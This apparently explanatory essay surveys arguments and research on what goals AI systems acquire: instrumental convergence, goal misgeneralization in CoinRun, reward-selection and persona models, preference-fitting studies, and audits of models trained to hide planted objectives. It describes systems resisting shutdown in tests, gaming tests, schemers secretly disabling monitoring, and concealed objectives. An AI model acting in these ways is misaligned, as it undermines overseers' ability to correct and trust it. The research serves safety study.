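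If real agents would behave this way, developers have an easy way to make them safe. If a clever agent would instead see that the flocks of sheep are much the same, the number of endings is a poor guide to what it will do, both here and in the original argument. A defender of the theorem could say that goals might well depend on the difference between a world full of paperclips and a world full of staples, but not on the difference between two ways of counting sheep. I find this plausible, but it is a claim about which goals minds are likely to have, and the theorem was supposed to hold without such a claim.

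### Having a reason and acting on it

Bostrom infers what agents are likely to pursue from what would be useful to them. Gallow (2024) rejects this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. He says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail.

Suppose an AI system's goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible before a deadline, and its computer produces a million digits a day. It can start now, or first spend ten days acquiring more computers. In some cases there is a 50% chance that its owners notice the attempt to get more computers and switch it off before it has calculated anything.

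| Days left | Computers it would have | Chance of being switched off | Average digits if it tries | Digits if it just calculates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0% | 180 million | 100 million |
| 15 | 2 | 0% | 10 million | 15 million |
| 100 | 2 | 50% | 90 million | 100 million |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 4.5 billion | 100 million |

In every row the system would benefit from more computers, so it has some reason to want them. In the two middle rows it does better to leave them alone. The last row shows why Bostrom worries about superintelligence in particular. If an agent could gain enormously and its goal had no upper limit, even a very risky attempt to get more computers would be worthwhile. But if the system wanted only 50 million digits, it would be certain to have them within 100 days just by calculating, so taking any risk would be a mistake.

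People have suggested to Gallow that a superintelligence would be more willing than we are to acquire resources because its costs would be much lower. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs will be low is assuming something about the agent's desires. A system that loved calculating, for example, might hate to stop even for a minute. His reply is less convincing for the costs in the table. A more capable system could get the same computers in one day instead of ten, with less chance of being caught, and that would improve its prospects for any goal that benefits from more computers.

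In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. On one obvious account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but whether it does so depends on what the action is compared with. Spending ten of the next 15 days getting a second computer helps a system calculate pi compared with sitting idle for all 15, but not compared with starting to calculate at once. Sharadin considers accounts based on probability and others based on whether an action fits the goal, and concludes that neither kind supports a dangerous form of instrumental convergence.

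Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one:

1. Certain things would help with a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
3. They are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

He is sure that money would help with many of his own goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument that AI systems will disempower humanity needs the third claim, and evidence for the first is very weak support for it. Turner and colleagues' result on shutdown doesn't establish the third claim either. It helps to answer people who say that we could simply switch off a system that was trying to take control, but it doesn't show that a system would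 try. They conjecture that optimal agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower anyone.

### What would random desires favour?

Gallow also tested the thesis directly. He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. He supposed that the strength of her desire for each possible outcome is drawn at random, independently and without favouring any outcome, and asked what she would do if she were perfectly rational.

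If we know only that an agent is rational and competent, we can't tell which of two actions it will prefer in a single choice. It is exactly as likely to prefer taking over a power station to dancing the Macarena as the other way round. Gallow found three biases when there are more than two actions or a series of choices.

The first bias is towards actions that leave less to chance. An action with a certain result is worth whatever that result is worth to Sia, which may be a great deal or very little. An action that might have any of fifty results is worth the average value of those results, which is seldom extreme, so it is less often the best action. This bias has little to do with Bostrom's list. Becoming more intelligent might even leave more to chance, because Sia can't know what she would choose afterwards.

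The second bias is towards Sia keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and later choose between a and b, or change them in a way that will make her choose a. Changing them leads to one outcome, while keeping them lets her choose the better of two others. If each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times in three.

The third bias is towards having more choices later, a result that agrees with Turner and colleagues' work. If Sia is offered a different prize on each of ten days and can accept only one, the first is her favourite only one time in ten, so she will probably wait. This differs from a bias towards staying alive, because it can favour risking death. For example, Sia might have to choose between a safe option that leaves her no more decisions and Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she survives.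 More of her possible plans begin with Russian roulette, so random desires tend to favour it.

Gallow adds that an action can be more likely than each alternative and still be unlikely, a point much like Klurl's about korrigibility. He concludes that the three biases at best weakly support the idea that a superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe.

One can object that random desires of this kind are hardly goals at all. If each outcome gets its own independent draw, Sia might love a world with 1,000 paperclips, loathe one with 1,001 and be indifferent to one with 1,002. We could learn many of her desires and still be unable to predict the rest. The minds we know of have more orderly preferences. Many want more of something, or want something to last, and pursuing such goals often requires resources and survival. If we drew at random from orderly goals instead, we would probably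 find more of the goals on Bostrom's list. Gallow could accept this, since he argues that we need to know more about what future AI systems will want. The objection supports the thesis only by assuming something about final goals, so the prediction no longer follows from rationality alone.

Even desire preservation, which Gallow considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, is in dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require it, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal, and so isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. But an agent often decides to change before it changes. A man who wants to finish a novel, and knows that a pill would make him stop caring about it, has a reason to refuse the pill while he still cares. The timing argument is stronger for goals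 that drift without the agent ever deciding to change them.

In tests, some AI systems have interfered with attempts to switch them off, but researchers disagree about why. The systems may have been trying to preserve themselves, or their instructions may not have made clear whether finishing the task took priority over allowing the shutdown.

### Why the final goals still matter

Defenders of instrumental convergence have a good reply to Thorstad's bank example: Thorstad leaves the money alone because he has other final goals, such as the welfare of the people in the bank. A mind that cared only about digits of pi would have no reason not to rob the bank except the risk of failing. If the orthogonality thesis is true, we can't assume that an intelligent mind will care about anyone in the bank.

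Thorstad answers that we can't assume the opposite either. Suppose he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. If we shuffle the values he assigns these four outcomes, as Turner and colleagues shuffle scores, he will prefer a crime in three quarters of the arrangements. But nobody would say he has a 75% chance of committing one, and listing more crimes he could commit would not raise that chance. His upbringing and his capacity to learn made some arrangements of his values far more likely than others.

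He expects something similar of a superintelligence that has a reasonable, if imperfect, capacity for moral learning and reasonable training data. A pessimist may doubt that training will work that well, since understanding what people value is different from valuing it. That disagreement is about what training does to a system's goals, and we can't settle it by knowing that the system reasons well.

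## Inferring an AI system's goals from its training

Developers choose how to train an AI system, and they can store every example they show it and every score they give it. Someone predicting the system's goals therefore has more evidence than a biologist studying a wasp, whose evolution nobody planned or recorded. The training record still doesn't reveal the goals directly, because training strengthens behaviour, and several different goals can produce the same behaviour.

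### How developers make a language model

A language model begins as a neural network with random parameters. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the network predicts what comes next in passages from an enormous collection of text. An algorithm called gradient descent then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes what a network has to learn to predict well. It can't reliably continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 without some way of multiplying. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, it needs some model of what each wants.

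After pre-training, the network can continue any document, but it is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it might produce a list of similar questions, because questions often come in lists. In post-training, the second stage, developers train the network on examples of helpful replies and then on reward. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and gradient descent makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score for a programming task may depend on whether the code passes tests, while the score for a conversation may come from another AI system that compares the reply with the company's written principles.

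The goals developers intend can differ from the ones they write down, and what the scoring rewards may differ from both. For example, a rater who can't check a claim may reward a reply that merely sounds honest. But a system can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is exactly right.

### A coin at the end of every level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a small network to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left of each level and has to reach a coin. The agent got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The obstacles and enemies varied from level to level, so the agent could not memorise a series of moves, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end.

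When Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward could not have favoured one goal over the other.

The mistake was easy to prevent. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level, and found this was enough to make the agent pursue coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to pursue coins that had been moved, without any reward in the new levels.

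Anyone who had looked at the original training levels could have seen that the goal was ambiguous, but predicting what the agent would learn instead was harder. It might have learned to keep moving right, or to reach the wall that the coin was always next to. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, as it would if it had learned to move right. However, the part of the agent that estimated future reward had learned a different substitute for the coin, giving the highest values to positions just in front of the wall.

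In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although the training reward had not favoured colour over shape. They expect networks to learn goals that are simpler than the intended one, or that the network has more chances to achieve in training, but this is only a rough guide.

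They also showed how an instrumental goal can become something like a final one. An agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When it was then tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

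These agents were tiny compared with today's language models, and the researchers designed the games to mislead the agents. The experiments show that training can produce the wrong goal even with the right reward, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

### Which motives does reward select?

In December 2025, the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, which resembles the way biologists reason about wasps. In this model, a network contains many "cognitive patterns", such as a drive to please the user, that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence if it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen that same pattern.

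To work out which patterns will do well, they draw a causal graph, in which arrows lead from each event to its effects. For a system that learns to write software, one path through the graph might be:

drive → code that passes the tests → high reward → training strengthens the drive → the drive influences the system that the company releases

A drive could aim at any point on this path, or at something beyond it. Three classes of motive fit the training well.

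| Motive | What the system wants for its own sake | Why it does well in training |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking reward or selection | High reward, or influence over the released system | It aims directly at what training selects for |
| Scheming | Something further off, such as a world full of paperclips | Influence after training would help it get this |
| A mixture of drives | Passing tests, pleasing the user and so on | In training, these things led to high reward |

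If each motive is perfectly adapted to training, all three produce the same behaviour there. For example, if a program can pass its tests by recognising them and printing the expected answers, any of the three motives would lead the system to cheat. A system that only wanted to write the software its developers had in mind would refuse, and would get less reward.

The differences appear after release. If a system could then secretly disable its monitoring software, a schemer might do so to gain power, while a system with a mixture of drives might never consider it because nothing like it had earned reward before. We therefore can't judge how worried to be just from seeing a system cheat on tests.

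Even a small difference in reward can determine which of two drives becomes dominant. As a simplified example, suppose one drive earns slightly more reward than another, so that each round of training raises its influence by 1% relative to the other's. If it starts with only a thousandth of the other's influence, it will catch up after about 700 rounds, and after 1,400 it will be about a thousand times as influential. But if the two drives cause the same behaviour in training, their relative influence doesn't change.

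The model therefore leaves a large role for priors. When several motives would be equally successful, the one a system ends up with depends on what is easy for its network to learn and what it has already learned in pre-training. Counting arguments are one attempt to supply such a prior. Priors can also matter when two motives would lead to different behavior, if the situation that separates them hardly ever comes up during training.

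A follow-up post in 2026 acknowledged that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main cause of AI motives. People sometimes take up an ideology after thinking about what matters, and an AI system might similarly revise its goals. The post also predicts that culture will matter. Much of what people want comes from other people rather than from natural selection, and AI systems that remember their work and communicate with one another may likewise acquire new goals after release. In that case, even a perfect account of training would tell us only which goals a system starts with.

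### Putting probabilities on a list of goals

In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) tried to quantify such considerations. He wrote it for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to accompany the scenario *AI 2027*. The forecast concerns Agent-3, an imaginary system that can do the work of human AI engineers. Kokotajlo and his colleagues Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland each estimated how likely various kinds of goals were to feature prominently in Agent-3's behavior.

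| What Agent-3 would pursue | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goals its developers wrote down | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended, even where they wrote something else | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went along with reward in training, including instrumental goals such as power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
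| Something else, such as goals from science fiction or moral philosophy | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Each column adds up to about 250% because a system can have several prominent goals at once, so each forecaster expected, on average, two or three of these kinds of goal to be prominent. All three thought it at least 80% likely that Agent-3 would pursue different goals in different circumstances. For example, it might usually do whatever earned reward but obey its written principles whenever they clearly forbade something.

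Kokotajlo favours the hypothesis that an AI ends up with an unintended version of the goals its developers wrote down or had in mind. For example, the written principles might tell Agent-3 to act in the best interests of humanity, while nearly all its reward comes from finishing research tasks for its company. If it concludes that humanity would be better off with slower AI progress, it may spend time complaining instead of finishing its tasks, and will get less reward. Training would then favour whatever interpretation of "the best interests of humanity" lets it get on with its work, leaving Agent-3 with a version of the written goal that its developers didn't intend.

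The largest disagreement is over whether a system will end up caring about reward, which Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance and Larsen 5%. The argument that it will is that a system that cares about anything else will sometimes pass up reward, and each time, training will push it towards caring about reward instead. Kokotajlo lists several replies. Such conflicts may be too rare to matter before training ends. Most people, with the possible exception of drug addicts, aren't obsessed with the reward signals in their own brains. Developers could also set traps by offering reward for something their written principles plainly forbid and checking whether the system takes it.

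Larsen's forecast would get a Brier score of 0.90 if reward did turn out to be prominent and almost zero if it did not, while Kokotajlo's would get 0.25 either way. But nobody has defined "prominently" precisely enough to score the forecasts. The gap between them also shows how little the arguments resolve the question, since the two men worked on the same scenario and were judging the same list.

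Kokotajlo suggests how an instrumental goal could become final in a system like Agent-3. A helpful assistant learns that gathering information and resources helps it complete tasks. At first, it works out each time why they would help. Training gradually removes this reasoning because it takes time and sometimes gets in the way. The system would then pursue resources for their own sake, like the agent that collected useless keys.

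*AI 2027* had to give its AI systems some particular goal, and it depicted them as coming to value such instrumental goals for their own sake. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that the team had thought this outcome perhaps 10% or 20% likely, and said that any specific goal they named would have been unlikely. All three forecasters gave 50% or more to the broader row of the table that includes this outcome. They were much more willing to predict Agent-3's goals in broad terms than in detail.

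### Characters learned from text

According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, a language model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, before it gets any reward. These include real people, fictional people and fictional AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one character, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. They propose predicting what the system will do by asking what sort of character the Assistant is.

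This would explain some behaviour that reward does not. When someone asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Researchers also wrote the start of a private thought for an older model, Claude Opus 4, and stopped just before the thought named a secret goal. The model completed it with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Anthropic's training encouraged this goal, but paperclips are a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. The completion is good evidence that the model draws on such writing, but poor evidence that Claude wanted paperclips, since the researchers had only asked it to finish a sentence.

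Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, a behavior it had learned from the description of the character without being trained on examples of it.

The persona model and the behavioural selection model can make different predictions about the same training. Suppose developers want an assistant to keep its instructions secret. They could reward it for claiming not to know them, or for replying that it can't discuss them, and both answers could earn the same reward. If we consider only the behaviour that earned reward, we would expect both to make the system better at keeping secrets. Marks and colleagues expect the first to also make the system more likely to lie in other situations, because a character who lies about its instructions is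 probably willing to lie about other things. They give the same kind of explanation for why training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people.

They also expect stories to affect how an AI behaves. They cite Tice and colleagues, who added descriptions of AI systems behaving well or badly to a model's pre-training text and found that the finished assistant behaved correspondingly better or worse. In the behavioural selection model, such text could affect behaviour only by changing the prior. The two accounts are partly compatible, because characters from the text could supply the prior and reward could then reshape it. They differ on how much of the characters remains afterwards.

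If the Assistant explains nearly everything a system does, analogy with humans should work better for a language model than for an octopus, because the model has learned from human writing. We would expect its dangerous motives to be familiar ones, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. If reward has reshaped the system more thoroughly, it could have drives that no human or fictional character has ever had. Networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from reward alone, without human games to imitate, so skilled pursuit of a goal doesn't require a human-like character.

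Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. On one view, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. On the opposite view, it is like a "shoggoth" (a monster from horror fiction) that plays the Assistant for alien reasons and might one day stop.

Intermediate cases are also possible. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a well-informed character who lies, or it could learn to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, no character would be lying, but the system as a whole would still deceive its users, and studying each character's honesty would not reveal the deception.

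One experiment counts against the idea that post-training changes only the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin. If it landed heads, Claude would have to calculate a probability involving dice, and if tails, help poison a city's water supply. Claude was predicting the rest of the user's message, not replying to it, but it gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Over many such messages, the same network before post-training usually gave each side about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected the model's predictions about the world. The network itself may have acquired those preferences, or the other characters it simulates may have taken on traits of the Assistant.

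Developers used far more reward-based training in 2025 than before, and one might have expected this to weaken the influence of characters from the training text. Marks and colleagues did not notice the persona model becoming a worse guide, but they did not measure this.

### Is a mismatch predictable?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that nobody can predict exactly what a superintelligence would want, but that we can predict it won't be what its developers intended. These claims are compatible, since someone who can't predict the winning lottery number can still be confident that a particular ticket will lose. But the comparison works only if training doesn't make the intended goal much more likely than any one ticket is to win.

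Their main argument is an analogy with evolution, which *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* summarises. Natural selection optimised humans purely for reproduction, yet we are happy to use contraception, so we shouldn't expect training to make a language model want what we train it for. Yudkowsky also uses food to show how hard the details are to foresee. An observer who knew what our ancestors needed might have expected their descendants to love bear fat with honey and salt flakes, but we actually buy ice cream. A blogger later made the dish and found that at least some people enjoy it more than ice cream, though the tasters were a very biased sample.

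Quintin Pope, who also rejects counting arguments, thinks evolution is a bad analogy for AI training. According to a summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he points out that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not make them want it. A language model learns about human values from its training text, so training could make it care about those values directly. This removes one obstacle to giving a model human values, although a model can understand a value without adopting it.

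Pope also argues that we should compare training with what a person learns in a lifetime. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which is mainly about sudden leaps in ability, he notes that animals go through billions of steps of learning, but what they learned is lost when they die. Evolution changes only what the next generation starts with, whereas each step of training changes the network that will go on to act. On this view, people's taste for ice cream is unsurprising. They eat it, their brains reward them, and they come to like it, much as an AI system comes to do what its developers have rewarded.

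One reply is that even if the comparison with a lifetime holds, whoever designs the rewards can still fail to get what they want. Imagine an engineer on the savannah 100,000 years ago who wants humans to have many descendants. She can't reward them for having great-grandchildren, because the reward would come too late to teach them anything. So she rewards them for eating sweet and fatty food, and their descendants invent ice cream. The humans have learned exactly what she rewarded, but her aim has still failed. AI developers are in her position whenever they can't score what they care about, though unlike her, they can change the rewards when they see unwanted behavior.

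Defenders also object to discarding evolution as an example altogether. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that evolution would still be evidence about AI even if we could fully explain one development in human history. Otherwise, we would have to discard nearly every argument from past cases, because the mechanism always differs somewhat. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, the pessimist says he keeps returning to evolution because it is the only known optimising process that produced a general intelligence. That is a good reason to study it, but a single case only weakly supports a confident prediction.

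*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* compares training to breeding animals. Unlike natural selection, a breeder knows what she wants and can choose accordingly. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks that if people bred a species for both intelligence and friendliness, and supervised the process carefully throughout, it might well keep working until the animals were far more capable than any human. However, breeders can select only for what they observe. Unlike a dog in a breeding programme, a scheming AI system might behave well because it knows it is in training.

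Gradient descent is also more precise than natural selection or breeding, because it adjusts the network's parameters directly and can do so after every batch of examples instead of once a generation. This makes it better at producing the behaviour that developers reward, but it can't distinguish between two goals that earn the same reward, as with the agent that ran past the coin.

CoinRun tests Yudkowsky and Soares's claim more directly than evolution does, because it involves the disputed kind of training. When the coin was always at the end, both parts of the claim held. Few people would have guessed that the agent would run through the wall, but anyone could have seen that it might well not learn to pursue coins. When the coin was moved in 2% of levels, a confident prediction of a mismatch would usually have been wrong. The mismatch was predictable in the first case because the training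 levels had a specific flaw. To predict a mismatch in a language model, we likewise need to know where the intended goal and some easier one earn the same reward, or where the easier one earns more. Training for very capable systems probably includes many such cases, and developers may not be able to find them all.

The chance of a mismatch also depends on what counts as one. If any difference counts, a mismatch is nearly certain and predicting one tells us little, since no two people have exactly the same goals either. That definition covers both an assistant that tells more white lies than its developers would like and one that would kill everyone to make paperclips. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland each gave less than a 50% chance that Agent-3 would prominently pursue the goals its developers wrote down, and less than 50% that it would prominently pursue the goals they intended. But they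 also gave a 40% to 70% chance that it would pursue an unintended version of those goals, which could be harmless or disastrous.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on the mismatch being disastrous. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions whether strange motives would have to be disastrous. Image-recognition programs make mistakes no person would make, which suggests they work quite differently from human sight, but they can still be reliable enough for practical use on images unlike those in their training. A system with alien drives might similarly behave well enough. The essay is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, but it agrees that it would be alarming to rely on such drives to keep a smarter-than-human system from taking power when it has the chance.

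## Testing and inspecting AI systems for their goals

Reasoning about how an AI system was trained usually leaves several goals it might have. Researchers can narrow them down by examining the system itself. They can offer it thousands of choices, change one detail of its situation at a time, and measure the activity inside its network. They can also plant a goal in a system and test whether people who haven't been told the goal can discover it.

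### Turning choices into a ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two situations they would prefer, "A" or "B". The 500 situations ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers usually asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options.

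They then looked for numbers, called utilities, that would explain the choices. They assumed that the utility of an outcome varies a little each time a question comes up, around an average μ and with a spread σ. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is a standard function that turns the result of the division into a probability. A result of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84% and 2 gives 98%.

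Suppose a model chooses $10,000 over a car, and the car over $1,000, 84% of the time each. If we set the spreads so that the square root is 1, these choices fit averages of 1 for the $10,000, 0 for the car and −1 for the $1,000. The averages predict that the model will choose $10,000 over $1,000 about 98% of the time. We did not use that comparison to find the averages, so we can use it to test them. If the model instead chose equally often between the two sums, no utilities would fit all three results, because the sums would need the same average but one has to be above the car and the other below it. With 500 outcomes, a computer adjusts all the averages and spreads together until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed ones.

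The fitted utilities matched the choices of more capable models better. The largest models gave circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) for fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes. Random answers would be circular for a quarter of sets, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. Mazeika and colleagues also estimated utilities from each network's internal activity as it processed a description of an outcome. In the larger models, these estimates predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This shows that the network contains information about the ranking, but not that the ranking drives its behaviour in general.

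Fitting a utility function to a model's choices can reveal preferences that asking it directly would not. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, although the model may deny favouring any country's people if asked.

### How stable is the ranking?

Models sometimes answer "A" whichever option is listed first. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in either order when Mazeika and colleagues raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They therefore interpret a constant "A" as indifference. Counting such answers as 50% for each option also improved their predictions of other choices. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) instead treats a choice that flips with the order as a response to the form of the question.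 Under either interpretation, the answer shows no preference between the two options, so a ranking built mostly from such answers would be poor evidence of what the model prefers.

Small changes in wording can matter too. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that a model asked which of two cities it would "put first" overwhelmingly chose the one that came first alphabetically. Anyone who had asked only that question might have mistaken alphabetical ordering for a preference between the cities.

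Mazeika and colleagues checked for such problems by translating the questions, adding typing errors, relabelling the options and placing the questions after long passages of software code. The utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it hardly changed. But none of these checks gave the model a different reason for choosing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no other task. They used 50 outcomes and fitted a separate set of utilities for each setting.

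| What might stay the same | Result across the five settings |
|---|---|
| The overall order of outcomes | Average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical |
| An outcome's exact place in the order | 61% of outcomes moved significantly between at least two settings |
| The exchange rate between two outcomes | For the median pair, the highest rate was 2.5 times the lowest |

Only the coarse ranking was therefore stable. The last two rows make the instability look somewhat worse than it is. The five settings form ten pairs, so each outcome had ten chances to show a significant difference, but only 22% of the individual comparisons showed one. The exchange rates can also exaggerate small changes, because they are ratios of utilities measured from a zero point at "no change". If an outcome's utility rises from 0.1 to 0.2, any exchange rate that divides by it is halved, even though the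 change in utility is small.

Some of the shifts would still matter to anyone worried about AI systems. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions when writing a video script, and in none in the other three settings.

Trhlik and colleagues don't try to determine whether a model's preferences change with the task or whether it is predicting what the user would want it to write. In the second case, the model would be like a speechwriter who chooses different arguments for different clients without changing her own opinions. Either way, someone who knew only the ranking from the bare questions would mispredict some of the model's choices in the essay. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues for fitting several rankings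 to the same model instead of one.

The answers researchers allow also affect the results. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first in the abstract and then in moral dilemmas, and inferred a ranking from each set of answers. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the two rankings correlated at only about 0.2. When it could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because its weakest preferences no longer counted. But when models could also give those answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they made too few firm choices to rank the values. A reported gap between a model's stated values and its choices may therefore come partly from the answer options.

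### Do the preferences affect what models do?

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show through their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applied the distinction to language models by comparing the principles they endorse with their decisions in concrete scenarios. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that those decisions were also hypothetical. A model asked whether it would divert a runaway trolley, for example, only describes what it would do.

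Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the one they chose. In one experiment, the models could do a shorter or longer version of the same task. They tended to choose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. In another, they avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. They also almost always preferred questions that called for the kind of thing models write when they are free to write anything.

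Someone reasoning only from reward might not have predicted the first result, since developers often reward models for doing tedious tasks. The persona selection model could explain the result, because people who write about tedious work usually complain about it. However, the choice required less of the models than of the mink that had to push a heavy door to reach water. A model gave up only the other task, so we can't infer from the experiment what else it would sacrifice to avoid sorting words.

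Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities to seven models, which correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant proposal summaries, technical failure reports and translations for a supposed competition. The researchers told them that if their entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others. A panel of other models compared the entries without knowing what was at stake.

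| Instructions compared | How often the panel preferred work from the first |
|---|---|
| Winning funds an outcome the model ranks high, or one it ranks low | 51% |
| A plea to try hard, or no plea | 77% |
| "You are a world-class essayist", or "a skilled essayist" | 61% |
| Winning funds something harmful, or no cause at all | 41% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could have done better work and that the panel would have noticed.

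Equal effort may not mean that a model has no preferences, since a surgeon can operate equally carefully on people she likes and people she dislikes. Developers train models to help with whatever the user asks, so equal effort may be a result of that training. The last row also shows that consequences can affect a model's work, although developers had probably trained the models to oppose the harmful causes. *Value Leakage* (2026) similarly reports that how long models persist at a task that earns a donation depends on who receives the money.

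A goal is supposed to help predict behaviour in varied circumstances, but the fitted utilities mostly predict more answers to the same kind of question. Mazeika and colleagues also tried a slightly different kind, open questions such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time, which is useful to a forecaster but well below the 94% for forced choices. A dangerous preference in a fitted ranking is therefore a reason to look for it in the model's actions, though it may not appear there.

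### Finding a planted goal

Nobody knows a model's natural preferences for certain, so methods for finding them can't be checked against a correct answer. In 2025 Samuel Marks and his colleagues therefore trained a model to have a known objective, which was to seek high scores in ways its developers would not intend. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams who had not been told the objective then investigated the model, and three of them identified it.

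The exercise showed that such an audit can work, but one model and four teams are too few to estimate how often. People also can't repeat it once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent instead of human teams, and 56 models instead of one. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests and trying to make users emotionally attached. They planted each behaviour in four copies of a language model, using a different combination of training methods for each copy, and trained all the copies not to confess.

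The agent could hold ordinary conversations with a model and sometimes had an additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second AI system that wrote many passages for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
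| A second AI system that set up many chats in which the model had to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second AI system that wrote many openings for the model's own replies | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| A way to push the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Marks and his colleagues had already used the methods in the second and third rows without a second AI system. Making a model write the user's message is useful because the model may reproduce the sort of user that appeared in its training. In one case, developers had trained a model to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. An agent limited to ordinary conversation with the model rarely discovered this. When the agent could make the model write user messages, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then checked how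 the model treated people from other companies. The agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the two versions of the model given the weaker training against confessing.

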